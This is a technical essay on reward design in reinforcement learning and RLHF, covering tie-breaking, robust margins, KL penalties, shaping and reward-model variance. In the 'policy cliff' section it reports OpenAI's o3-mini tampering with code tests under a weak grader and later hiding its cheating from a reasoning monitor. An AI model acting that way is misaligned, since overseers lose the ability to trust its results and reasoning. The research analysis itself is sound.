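Without a budget, some versions of reward design are computationally easy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes a procedure that takes a ranking of policies in an MDP and uses linear programming to find a reward that produces it, or reports that none exists. The running time is polynomial in the number of policies ranked. This resembles the easy case of policy teaching, because the designer must already know which policies are better. Nobody could write such a ranking for a language model, and RLHF exists largely because designers cannot say in advance which policy they want.

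The idealized policy, with its single known best response, is also the kind of follower that Bolte and colleagues regard as favorable. Neural networks can make the problem difficult again for either the leader or the follower. The leader's reward has to come from a network that cannot set the score of each answer separately, so correcting one score shifts others, and the designer has to find the best compromise. The follower's policy is also a neural network, and training it is not a convex problem, so finding the true best response to a reward may itself be hard.

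These features make the general hardness results relevant to RLHF, but they do not prove that RLHF is hard. Proving this would require rewriting a known hard problem as a reward-design problem with a KL penalty and realistic networks, and none of the reductions above does this.

Designers can also avoid part of the difficulty by defining the follower's response as the policy that a particular training run produces, rather than the best policy that any training could produce. Evaluating a reward then takes one training run. This may require a lot of compute, but it removes the step that put the polynomial problems beyond NP. Searching through possible rewards may still be hard, and the reward that works best for one training algorithm may not work best for another.

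Worst-case hardness also doesn't establish how hard typical instances are. A reduction shows that any fast algorithm would fail on some instances, and these are often artificial, such as a dial whose base-3 digits encode a logical formula. Zhang and Parkes proved policy teaching hard but still solved moderately sized problems exactly, and STAR avoids the knapsack problem on trees by using a slightly larger budget. A designer can also gain from anticipating the policy without finding the best possible reward, as long as the reward does better than a reward model trained only to predict human judgments. A local search might find such a reward.

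## A grid world with two equally good paths: how the follower breaks ties

In the knapsack construction, the bonus for turning left exactly covered the agent's loss, which left the agent indifferent. It turned left because of the assumption that an indifferent agent does what the leader wants. Wu and colleagues use a small grid world to show how much can depend on that assumption.

The follower crosses the grid to one of two goals, which are worth 3 and 2 to it, and delay does not reduce its reward. The leader earns 1 if the follower ends up at the goal worth 2, and 0 otherwise. The leader can add a bonus $x$ to the path to that goal, within a budget of 1.

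For any bonus below 1, the path to the leader's goal is worth less than 3 to the follower, so it takes the other path, which is worth 3. A bonus of 1, the whole budget, makes the two paths equal. The game is then worth 1 to the leader under optimistic tie-breaking, where the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, and 0 under pessimistic tie-breaking, where it doesn't. In the two-by-two game of the first section, a pessimistic leader could move slightly past the tie and lose almost nothing. Here it can't, because reaching the tie uses the whole budget.

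We can't always avoid such trouble by allowing only rewards that leave the follower a single best response. Wu and colleagues show this with another example, in which no such reward exists. To see how this can happen, suppose the follower can reach a goal by going right and then up, or up and then right, and the leader can place a bonus only on the goal itself. Any bonus raises the value of both routes by the same amount, so they stay tied. The tie is harmless unless the leader also cares which route the follower takes.

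### Why the response jumps

In the two-goal example, raising the bonus $x$ from 0.99 to 1.01 (with a larger budget) increases the follower's total from 3 to 3.01 and the leader's payoff from 0 to 1. The follower's best total is the larger of 3 and $2+x$, which is continuous with a kink at $x=1$, but the path that achieves it changes abruptly there.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, works out how general this is. If every reward in a Markov decision process with discount factor $\gamma$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the value of each action, assuming optimal play afterwards, changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, changing the rewards by at most 0.01 changes these values by at most 0.1. A small change in the rewards therefore cannot make a clearly worse action optimal.

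An action tied for best has no such protection. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any one of the tied actions strictly better than the rest, so a follower that used to pick one of them may have to switch to another. Randomizing doesn't prevent the jump. A follower that chose evenly among $m$ tied actions must put all its probability on the one that is now best, so a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of its probability moves at once, which is half for two tied actions and 90% for ten.

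Jumps of this kind can also leave a pessimistic leader with no best choice, as in the two-by-two game. The leader in the grid world does have one, because there are finitely many policies without randomness and so its worst-case payoff can take only finitely many values. It would no longer have one if the budget were 2 and half of any bonus the follower collects were subtracted from the leader's payoff. A bonus of 1.01 would then yield 0.495, and smaller bonuses still above 1 would yield slightly more, but at exactly 1 a hostile follower would go to the wrong goal and the leader would get nothing.

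### Rewards with room to spare

Suppose the leader in the original example, whose objective does not subtract the bonus, has a budget of 1.2. The wanted path is optimal for the follower at every bonus of 1 or more. An optimistic leader gets a value of 1 from any of these bonuses, so software that looks for an optimistic solution may well return $x=1$. A bonus of 1.2 gives the leader the same value without relying on the follower to break a tie in the leader's favor.

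The repair that Wu and colleagues propose is to choose a reward from the interior of the region where the wanted behavior stays optimal. Let $\pi$ be the policy the leader wants and $x$ its vector of bonuses. The *margin* of $x$ is the distance by which the bonuses can change, in any direction, before $\pi$ stops being a best response:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \sup\{\delta \ge 0 : \pi \in BR(x') \text{ whenever } \|x'-x\|\le\delta\}.$$

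In the example, a bonus of 1 has a margin of zero, and a bonus of 1.2 has a margin of 0.2. With a positive margin, the follower also responds the same way if it misperceives the bonuses or values them slightly differently than the leader assumed, as long as the error is smaller than the margin.

A positive margin also keeps ties from affecting the leader's payoff, if that payoff depends only on visits to the cells where the leader can place bonuses. Suppose another policy $\pi'$ is tied with $\pi$ at an interior point. The follower's advantage from choosing $\pi$ over $\pi'$ is a linear function of the bonuses. It is zero at that point and never negative nearby, so, being linear, it is zero everywhere. The two policies must then have the same discounted visits to each bonus cell, because otherwise some change in the bonuses would break the tie. Ties like the one between two routes to the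 same goal can remain, but the leader gets the same payoff whichever policy the follower chooses.

According to Wu and colleagues, such a reward exists with no loss of optimistic value if some optimistic solution leaves part of the budget unspent. An argument for a leader of the same kind uses the unspent budget to raise that solution's bonuses slightly, in proportion to what the leader earns in each cell. Every policy then becomes more attractive to the follower in proportion to its value to the leader. Among the policies that were tied, the leader's favorite gains the most, so the follower now prefers it too. If several were equally good for the leader, it doesn't matter which of them the follower picks, and a further tiny adjustment moves the bonuses into the interior of one region. Policies that were strictly worse for the follower stay worse if the increase is small enough.

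Leftover budget is also necessary. If a robust solution exists, the leader can lower one of the bonuses by less than the margin without changing what the follower does, which gives an optimistic solution that uses less than the full budget. In the original example, the only optimistic solution uses the full budget, so no robust solution can match its value of 1.

Wu and colleagues' existence theorem covers leaders who earn their payoff in the bonus cells, and the general case is open. The theorem fits a defender who plants decoys in a computer network, makes them attractive, and gains when an intruder goes for one. The restriction on the leader's payoff matters. Suppose that, in the grid with two routes to one goal, the leader earns 1 only if the follower goes right first. The optimistic value is then 1 without any spending, but no bonus on the goal can prevent the follower from going up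 first.

### Followers that make mistakes

Followers may also optimize imperfectly. How much this can hurt the leader depends on the gap $b$ in the follower's expected reward between its best policy and the best policy not tied with it. Wu and colleagues bound the leader's loss for a follower that errs at a rate $\tau$ when the discount factor is below 1. A simple bound of this type shows how the loss depends on $b$.

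Suppose the follower's mistakes cost it at most $\tau$ per step in expectation. With discounting, they cost at most $\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \tau/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A policy that sometimes errs at random earns the same, for both players, as some lottery over policies without randomness. Every losing ticket in that lottery costs the follower at least $b$, so all the losing tickets together can have a probability of at most $\tau/(b(1-\gamma))$. If the leader loses at most $M$ when the follower switches to another policy, then

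$$\text{leader's expected loss} \;\le\; \frac{M\,\tau}{b\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $M=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.01$ and $b=0.5$, the leader loses at most 0.2. Halving the gap $b$ to 0.25 doubles the bound to 0.4. At $b=0.1$ the bound is 1, which adds no information because the leader's loss was already known to be at most 1.

The gap sets a lower bound on the margin. Changing each reward by at most $\delta$ changes the value of any policy by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy remains the best as long as $\delta < b(1-\gamma)/2$. With the same numbers, a gap of 0.5 guarantees a margin of at least 0.025. The leader wants both to be large and can use leftover budget to increase them.

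In numerical experiments on several test cases, Wu and colleagues found that their solution was more robust than the standard approach and required little extra computation.

How much a leader gains from the robust version depends partly on which solution a solver happens to return for the optimistic one. An optimistic problem can have many solutions that are equally good by its own standard, but some may be safe and others fragile. Numerical experiments also can't show how often real followers would cause the losses the robust method guards against.

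### What the KL penalty does to ties

With a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had in the reference model, so a language model has no tie to break. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that the single best policy gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. To see what happens when the rewards differ, divide the closed-form solution for one answer by that for another:

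$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model explains a proof in words nine times as often as in symbols. If the reward model scores both explanations equally, the trained model will keep that ratio.

A small change in reward can break an exact tie, though. The table shows how often the policy gives the first of two answers when the reference model gives both equally often and the first scores slightly higher.

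| β | Lead of 0 | Lead of 0.01 | Lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta=0.01$, a lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. In the example about proofs, if the explanation in symbols scores 0.05 higher, its share rises from 10% under the reference model to 94%.

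With the penalty, the first answer's share changes gradually instead of jumping, and $\beta$ sets how gradually. The share rises from 12% to 88% as the answer's lead goes from $-2\beta$ to $2\beta$. For $\beta=1$, that rise is spread over four points of reward. For $\beta=0.01$, it takes only 0.04 points, which is much smaller than the error anyone should expect in a reward model's scores.

Small values of $\beta$ do occur in practice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators, uses 0.01 for generating images from text and 0.02 for editing them, because editing is more prone to collapse. In the language-model experiments described below, Xu set the coefficient to 0.001. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the training code sums the divergence over an answer. Training may also stop long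 before the policy reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

Xu proves a limit on how steep the slope can be for a related penalty, a bonus of weight $\alpha$ for randomness in the policy. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

For a single choice with no future rewards, $\gamma=0$ and the bound is $\varepsilon/2\alpha$. The proof carries over to the KL penalty in that case, because the reference probabilities only shift the scores by fixed amounts. So at $\beta=0.01$, changing each reward by no more than 0.01 could move half of the policy's probability. At $\beta=0.001$, the bound permits a complete change of behavior when rewards change by 0.002. The policy responds continuously, but a designer making small corrections to a reward model would hardly be able to tell that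 response from a sudden jump.

### Does the policy cliff explain failures in language models?

Xu uses the theory to explain a wide range of problems with trained language models, including sudden changes of style, ignored instructions and faked reasoning. Xu argues that rewards for language contain many ties, because many wordings are equally good and a correct final answer earns the same reward however the model reaches it. Xu also argues that these ties make a policy prone to abrupt changes.

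The mathematics is sound, and the premise about ties is plausible. A designer can even use the jumps. If short and long solutions earn the same reward for being correct, a small penalty for length makes the short ones strictly better. Xu cites work by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who trained a model to hit a length stated in the prompt. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.0003 points for each token (a word or piece of a word) above or below the target. The model learned to control its length without losing accuracy. But this rule deducts 0.3 points for missing the target by 1,000 tokens, which is too much of the reward to be only a tie-breaker.

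The evidence for unwanted jumps is weaker. In one case that Xu discusses, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests for its code when a weak grader rewarded it for passing them, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. A grader that penalized tampering led to honest solutions. A tie isn't needed to explain either result, because cheating earned more reward under one grader and less under the other, and the difference between the graders was large. In a follow-up, researchers also penalized the model when its written reasoning revealed a hack, and it learned to cheat without saying so. Xu presents this as a jump between strategies, but the theorem is about arbitrarily small changes in reward, and Xu acknowledges that the size of the change here is unknown.

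Instruction-following is a better test because the theory makes a definite prediction about it. Xu cites experiments by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, who trained several models to reason by rewarding correct answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 13.6% to 28.4% accuracy on mathematics, but the share of prompts on which it followed every constraint, such as a required format or length, fell from 16% to 10.5%. Xu's explanation is that a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not it follows the constraints, so the model has no incentive to follow them.

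That explains why training doesn't improve obedience, but not why it makes obedience worse. If obedient and disobedient correct answers get the same reward, the KL-penalized optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. Obedience can still fall overall if correct answers were less obedient than wrong ones in the reference model, because training shifts probability towards correct answers. Otherwise the fall must come from the way training departs from that optimum. Comparing obedience among correct answers only, before and after training, would help distinguish these explanations.

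To test the theory directly, Xu also trained a large text-and-image model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with three reward models, for safety, human values and general tasks. Xu then slightly modified the safety reward model and repeated the training, keeping the data and the other two reward models the same. The two trained models performed quite differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. In another run, Xu kept the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. This also changed the results considerably.

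These results show sensitivity, but not a cliff. Xu doesn't state how large the modification to the safety model was, so readers can't compare it with the change in behavior. Xu also doesn't compare two runs with identical rewards, despite noting elsewhere that training noise makes results vary between runs. And because the experiment used a KL penalty, the optimal policy couldn't truly jump, so the theory could predict at most a steep slope. A convincing test would blend the old reward model into the new one in small steps, train several times at each step, and look for a place where behavior changes much faster than elsewhere. Xu lists the lack of such systematic experiments as a limitation.

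Xu's training set-up could produce extreme sensitivity even without ties in the theory's sense. It compared eight answers to each prompt and normalized the rewards within the group, which usually means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If four answers score 1.00 and four score 1.05, their normalized rewards are $-1$ and $+1$, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. A small error in the reward model can therefore affect the policy as much as a large difference in quality.

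### Equally good answers during training

Tied paths keep their original odds at the optimum, but training may not reach it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, even when others are just as good. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it, and designers have to tune the penalty carefully.

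At first this looks odd, because expected reward is the same for any mixture of equally good answers. The pressure comes from the way a policy improves. Suppose it has one adjustable score $\theta_i$ per answer and chooses answers with probability $p_i \propto e^{\theta_i}$. Following the gradient of expected reward without a KL penalty changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

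where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same $r_i$, but the one with the larger $p_i$ gains faster. It comes up more often, so training reinforces it more often.

The effect can be large. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 10% of the time, another correct answer 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the wrong answer earns 0. When training has made the policy right 99% of the time, it gives the first answer about 95% of the time and the second about 4%. The first answer was twice as likely as the second and is now more than 20 times as likely, even though both earn the same reward. The KL-penalized optimum would have kept the ratio at 2 to 1.

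*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a similar model with several good and several bad answers, and splits the KL divergence into parts. One part measures how far the total share of good answers has moved from the reference policy, and the rest measures how the mix has changed within the good answers and within the bad ones. A designer can penalize the whole divergence or only the first part. This choice matters for ties because penalizing only the first part does nothing to preserve variety among good answers.

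*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the current policy. Rare outcomes then count for more when they occur, which cancels the advantage of being common. The policy ends up producing outcomes with probabilities proportional to their rewards, so equally good outcomes become equally likely. A KL penalty can then pull this distribution towards the reference policy without also having to prevent a collapse. The method breaks ties differently from standard RLHF, and a designer might not want that. If the reference model is more likely to produce plain wording than equally correct but eccentric wording, there may be good reasons to keep that tendency.

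A steady reward curve would not reveal any of this. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* replaces numerical scores with yes-or-no verdicts from a fixed judge and reports much less variation in reward during training than with learned reward models. On Xu's account, yes-or-no rewards should make the problem worse by creating more ties. That result is compatible with Xu's account because a policy can drift between tied answers with no change in its reward, just as the follower in the grid world earns 3 on either path.

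Wu and colleagues' repair has a simple counterpart for language models, where no budget limits the scores. If two answers start out equally likely, the policy will prefer the first 95% of the time when its reward is higher by $\beta\log 19$, or about $3\beta$. If the reward model may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ on each answer, a true lead of $3\beta + 2\varepsilon$ is enough. At $\beta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that lead is 0.23, of which 0.2 covers errors in the reward model.

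But a designer needs to know which answers should win before giving them a margin, and in language many answers are equally good. The designer may want to keep both answers in a tie, and a margin for either would then be a mistake. Without a margin, though, the reward model's errors determine which answer survives when $\beta$ is small.

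## Rewards for an agent that plans or learns imperfectly

If the follower always finds the best policy for its reward, a designer who knows the true utility should use that utility as the reward. Few followers can do this, because a planner may look only a few moves ahead and a learner may run out of time. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. A win comes only at the end of a game, so the program has little to learn from. The designer might get more wins by also rewarding the program for capturing the opponent's queen.

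Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into an optimization problem. They put evolution in the designer's place, with reproductive fitness as the true utility. The reward is whatever evolution has built an animal to seek or avoid. For an artificial agent, Sorg writes the problem as

$$r^* \in \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h)\;\big|\;h\sim M\langle G(r)\rangle\,\big].$$

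Here $G(r)$ is the agent guided by the reward $r$, $M$ is its environment, and $h$ is the resulting history of observations and actions. $u(h)$ is the true utility of that history, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer searches. The policy is whatever the agent actually does, including its mistakes, rather than a best response to the reward as in the bilevel problem of the first section. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true utility, the best reward in it can't do worse than the true utility, and the interesting cases are those where it does better.

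### A bonus for a short-sighted agent

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor. It can take a small prize worth 1, which ends the episode, or walk to a gate, which earns nothing. At the gate it can take a large prize worth 10, which also ends the episode, or walk back. The designer and the agent both discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The best plan is to walk to the gate and take the large prize, which is worth $0.9\times 10 = 9$ at the start.

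An agent that looks one step ahead compares only immediate rewards. If its reward is the designer's true utility, it takes the small prize, because 1 is more than 0. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for arriving at the gate, the agent walks there instead. It then compares 10 with 0 and takes the large prize. The designer, who doesn't count the bonus, gets 9 instead of 1.

An agent that looks two steps ahead would find the large prize without the bonus. But if an agent looks three steps ahead and replans at every step, the bonus keeps it from ever taking the prize. At the gate, this agent can take 10 immediately, or it can walk back, return for another bonus and then take the prize, which is worth $0 + 0.9\times 3 + 0.81\times 10 = 10.8$. So it walks back, and it faces the same choice each time it returns.

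A bonus of 2 would have been safe, because the detour would then be worth only 9.9. But the designer has to know the size of the large prize to work that out.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Loops like this one also happen in practice. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and rode in circles to collect a bonus meant to guide it.

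The slides present a remedy by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays a bonus of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over $H$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$, since everything in between cancels. If the process goes on forever, or ends in a state with zero potential, the first term vanishes. All policies then gain or lose the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the best ones stay the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the decision process.

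In the corridor, let the gate have a potential of $10/3$ and everything else a potential of zero. Arriving at the gate then earns a bonus of 3, as before, but leaving it in either direction gives a penalty of 3.33. A lap earns $3 - 0.9\times 3.33 = 0$. The table shows what the designer gets from each agent.

| Reward | Looks 1 step ahead | Looks 2 steps ahead | Looks 3 or more steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
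| True utility | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Plain bonus of 3 at the gate | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Potential-based bonus | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Potential-based shaping can therefore change what a limited agent does without changing what an ideal agent would do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis show in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that, for an agent that looks $H$ steps ahead, the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ remains and serves as an estimate of the value of the state where the look-ahead stops. Chess programs have long scored board positions in the same way. If $\Phi$ is each state's value under optimal play, the estimate is exact and even a one-step planner acts optimally, so no reward can do better for an agent whose only flaw is limited depth.

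In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects it with experience. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates include the potentials.

Agents with other flaws may need more than a potential, which adjusts a plan's value according to where the plan ends. An ordinary reward can depend on every step. That matters for planners that estimate values from random samples, because they make errors throughout the search. In Sorg's experiments with such planners, including some on the board game Othello, freely designed rewards did better than scores applied only at the end of the search.

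### How the best reward depends on the agent

Singh and colleagues tested their idea on a Q-learning agent that lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking doesn't raise fitness directly, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

The researchers tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. An ideal planner wouldn't need the penalty, because it would work out that it has to drink in order to eat. The size of the penalty mattered too. The best penalty was 0.04, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. Some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

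*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* varies the agent's ability directly. A bird lives in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The true utility is the number of worms eaten. The bird plans $d$ steps ahead, so if the worm is more than $d$ steps away, all actions look equally good and the bird picks one at random.

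To help the bird, Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions it hadn't taken recently in its current position. This reward equals $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mix of this reward and the true utility.

At depth 0 the mix made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan ignores its reward. It also made no difference from depth 8 on, because the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and the true utility was already optimal. At the depths in between, the best mix did much better than the true utility. At some of them, it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

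A reward can also offset flaws other than a depth limit. In a second experiment, the bird had no depth limit but could see the worm only when standing on it, and its model of the world didn't account for this.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Plans with the true utility | less than 0.01 |
| Plans with the best mix | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

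Planning with the true utility was far worse than not planning. The best mix weighted the reward for neglected actions at 0.99 and the reward for eating at 0.15.

The best reward also depends on the agent's lifetime. In an experiment by Sorg, a Q-learning agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Eating worms was easy to learn, but fishing took about 12,000 steps. The best reward led the agent to live on worms when its lifetime was 25,000 steps or less, and to fish when it was 26,000 or more. A designer with a short training run may therefore do best with a reward that steers the agent away from what an expert would do.

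These results show that better rewards exist, but the original work found them by exhaustive search. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that this search doesn't scale.

### Adjusting the reward while the agent acts

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with an algorithm called PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), which improves the reward during a single lifetime. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$. At each step:

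1. The agent plans a few steps ahead with the current reward, which gives each action $a$ a score $Q(a;\theta)$.
2. It picks an action with probability $\mu(a)\propto e^{\tau Q(a;\theta)}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly it favors high scores.
3. The algorithm observes the true utility of the result.
4. It changes $\theta$ to make recent actions more likely, in proportion to the utility that followed them.

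The last step requires knowing how the weights affect the agent's choices. For the probabilities above, this is

$$\nabla_\theta \log\mu(a) = \tau\Big(\nabla_\theta Q(a;\theta) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\theta Q(b;\theta)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q(a;\theta)$ is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it starts with $a$. In the corridor, a one-step agent expects one gate bonus from walking and none from taking the small prize. If it sometimes walks by chance and then finds the large prize, PGRD raises the weight on the gate bonus. PGRD follows an estimate of a *hypergradient*, the gradient of the leader's objective that accounts for how the follower's response changes with the leader's choice.

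Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights converge under certain conditions, typically to a local optimum. In a version of the worm world where food was never more than six steps away, PGRD improved the results of agents that planned up to five steps ahead. It didn't help agents that planned six steps ahead, for which the true utility was already the best reward.

Agents were also tested with a false map that left out the walls between corridors. With a separate weight for every pair of observation and action, agents at every planning depth still reached the best possible result. But learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct map, and the agents that planned furthest ahead learned most slowly.

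A reward with that many weights can make the agent follow any policy, whatever map the agent has. The designer can make a planner with unlimited depth score actions as $C(o,a)$ by setting the reward to $C(o,a)$ minus the discounted future score that the planner expects. This corrects for the false map, but the reward then effectively specifies a policy, and it would have to change if the map changed.

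### Reward models that teach slowly

Language models are trained for only a limited number of steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the reward model affects what a policy can learn in that time.

They look at policy-gradient training. In the simple version from the previous section, which has no KL penalty, each answer's adjustable score changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The average reward $\bar r$ then rises at the rate

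$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i p_i^2\,(r_i-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r).$$

The right-hand side is the *reward variance*, which measures how much the reward model's scores vary across the answers the policy gives. If the variance is close to zero, the average reward hardly changes.

That bound applies to one moment, but Razin and colleagues proved that training can't speed up quickly afterward, even for policies that write answers one token at a time, as language models do. The time needed to raise the expected reward, or the true utility, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so cutting the initial variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

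A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks pairs of answers, not on how far apart their scores are. Suppose two reward models score three answers from a policy.

| Answer | Share of output | True utility | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 49.95% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks every pair correctly. Model B scores gibberish above the mediocre answer, so it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly. But almost all of model A's range goes to marking down gibberish, which the policy hardly ever produces, so its variance is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for model B. At the start of training, the odds of the good answer over the mediocre one grow 50 times as fast with model B as with model A. Without a KL penalty, both models would eventually lead the policy to the good answer, and they differ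 only in how long that takes.

Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for policies with one adjustable score per answer. For any starting policy, the true utility improves arbitrarily slowly under some perfectly accurate reward model, and much faster under another that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second model gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others, which speeds up learning only if the starting policy already gives that answer reasonably often.

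The best reward model also depends on the policy. If one reward model gives high reward only to good answer A and another only to good answer B, a policy that almost never gives B will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that almost never gives A.

### Testing accuracy against variance

To test this, Razin and colleagues needed a true utility they could measure, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they used each of the six, and ArmoRM itself, to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language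 model.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

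Training on the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true utility much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even ArmoRM itself raised it more slowly than one of the learned models. As in the corridor example, the true utility wasn't the best reward for a limited learner.

After one pass, the gain in true utility had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance, −0.40 with its accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from a handful of reward models. The researchers built one of the models to be accurate but slow, and they warn that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

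The reward model's accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With a learned reward, true utility levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors. This was most likely with models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers. Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true utility while diverging less from the starting policy.

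A second experiment used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model raised true utility most depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true utility didn't rise correspondingly.

Designers can't solve the problem of low variance just by multiplying the scores by a constant. This raises the variance, but training estimates its gradient from a sample of answers, and the noise in that estimate grows too. In preliminary tests, multiplying the scores didn't change the pattern of results. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to separate good and bad answers by a wider margin, but how best to raise the variance is still an open question.

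The concern about variance doesn't apply to best-of-$N$ sampling, where a system generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Whether a designer should worry about variance therefore depends on how the follower optimizes.

### When the learner gets stronger

A reward tuned to one learner's weakness may mislead a stronger learner, as the plain bonus did in the corridor. The fishing experiment shows the same problem when a learner has more time. With the best reward for 25,000 steps, the agent settled into eating worms for 0.04 per step. An agent with the best reward for 26,000 steps started more slowly but earned more per step once it had learned to fish.

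Sorg and colleagues conjecture that redesigning rewards matters less as agents become less limited, and the planning-depth experiment is consistent with this. However, they searched for a new reward at each depth, so the result doesn't show that a reward chosen for depth 3 would be harmless at depth 8. They also reused one reward, with rounded weights, in two environments, where it earned about 99% and 97% of the best possible result. But the agent was the same in both, so that test provides little evidence about how the reward would work for a stronger agent.

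In RLHF the learner changes even within a single run, since training is supposed to improve it. A reward model that separates the first policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to a later policy's answers, so a designer would have to measure the variance of its scores again during training.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem when the designer knows the true utility, because it leaves the best policy unchanged however capable the agent becomes. But it would also preserve the flaws of a flawed reward model. PGRD can keep adjusting the reward as the agent changes, but it needs continuing observations of the true utility. In RLHF, that would mean asking people for new judgments throughout training.

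## A reward model fitted once and then optimized against

In ordinary RLHF, the designer is a leader who fits the reward model to comparisons and ignores how the follower, the policy, will respond. The slow learners in the last section gained too little from accurate rewards, but a policy that optimizes well moves towards answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

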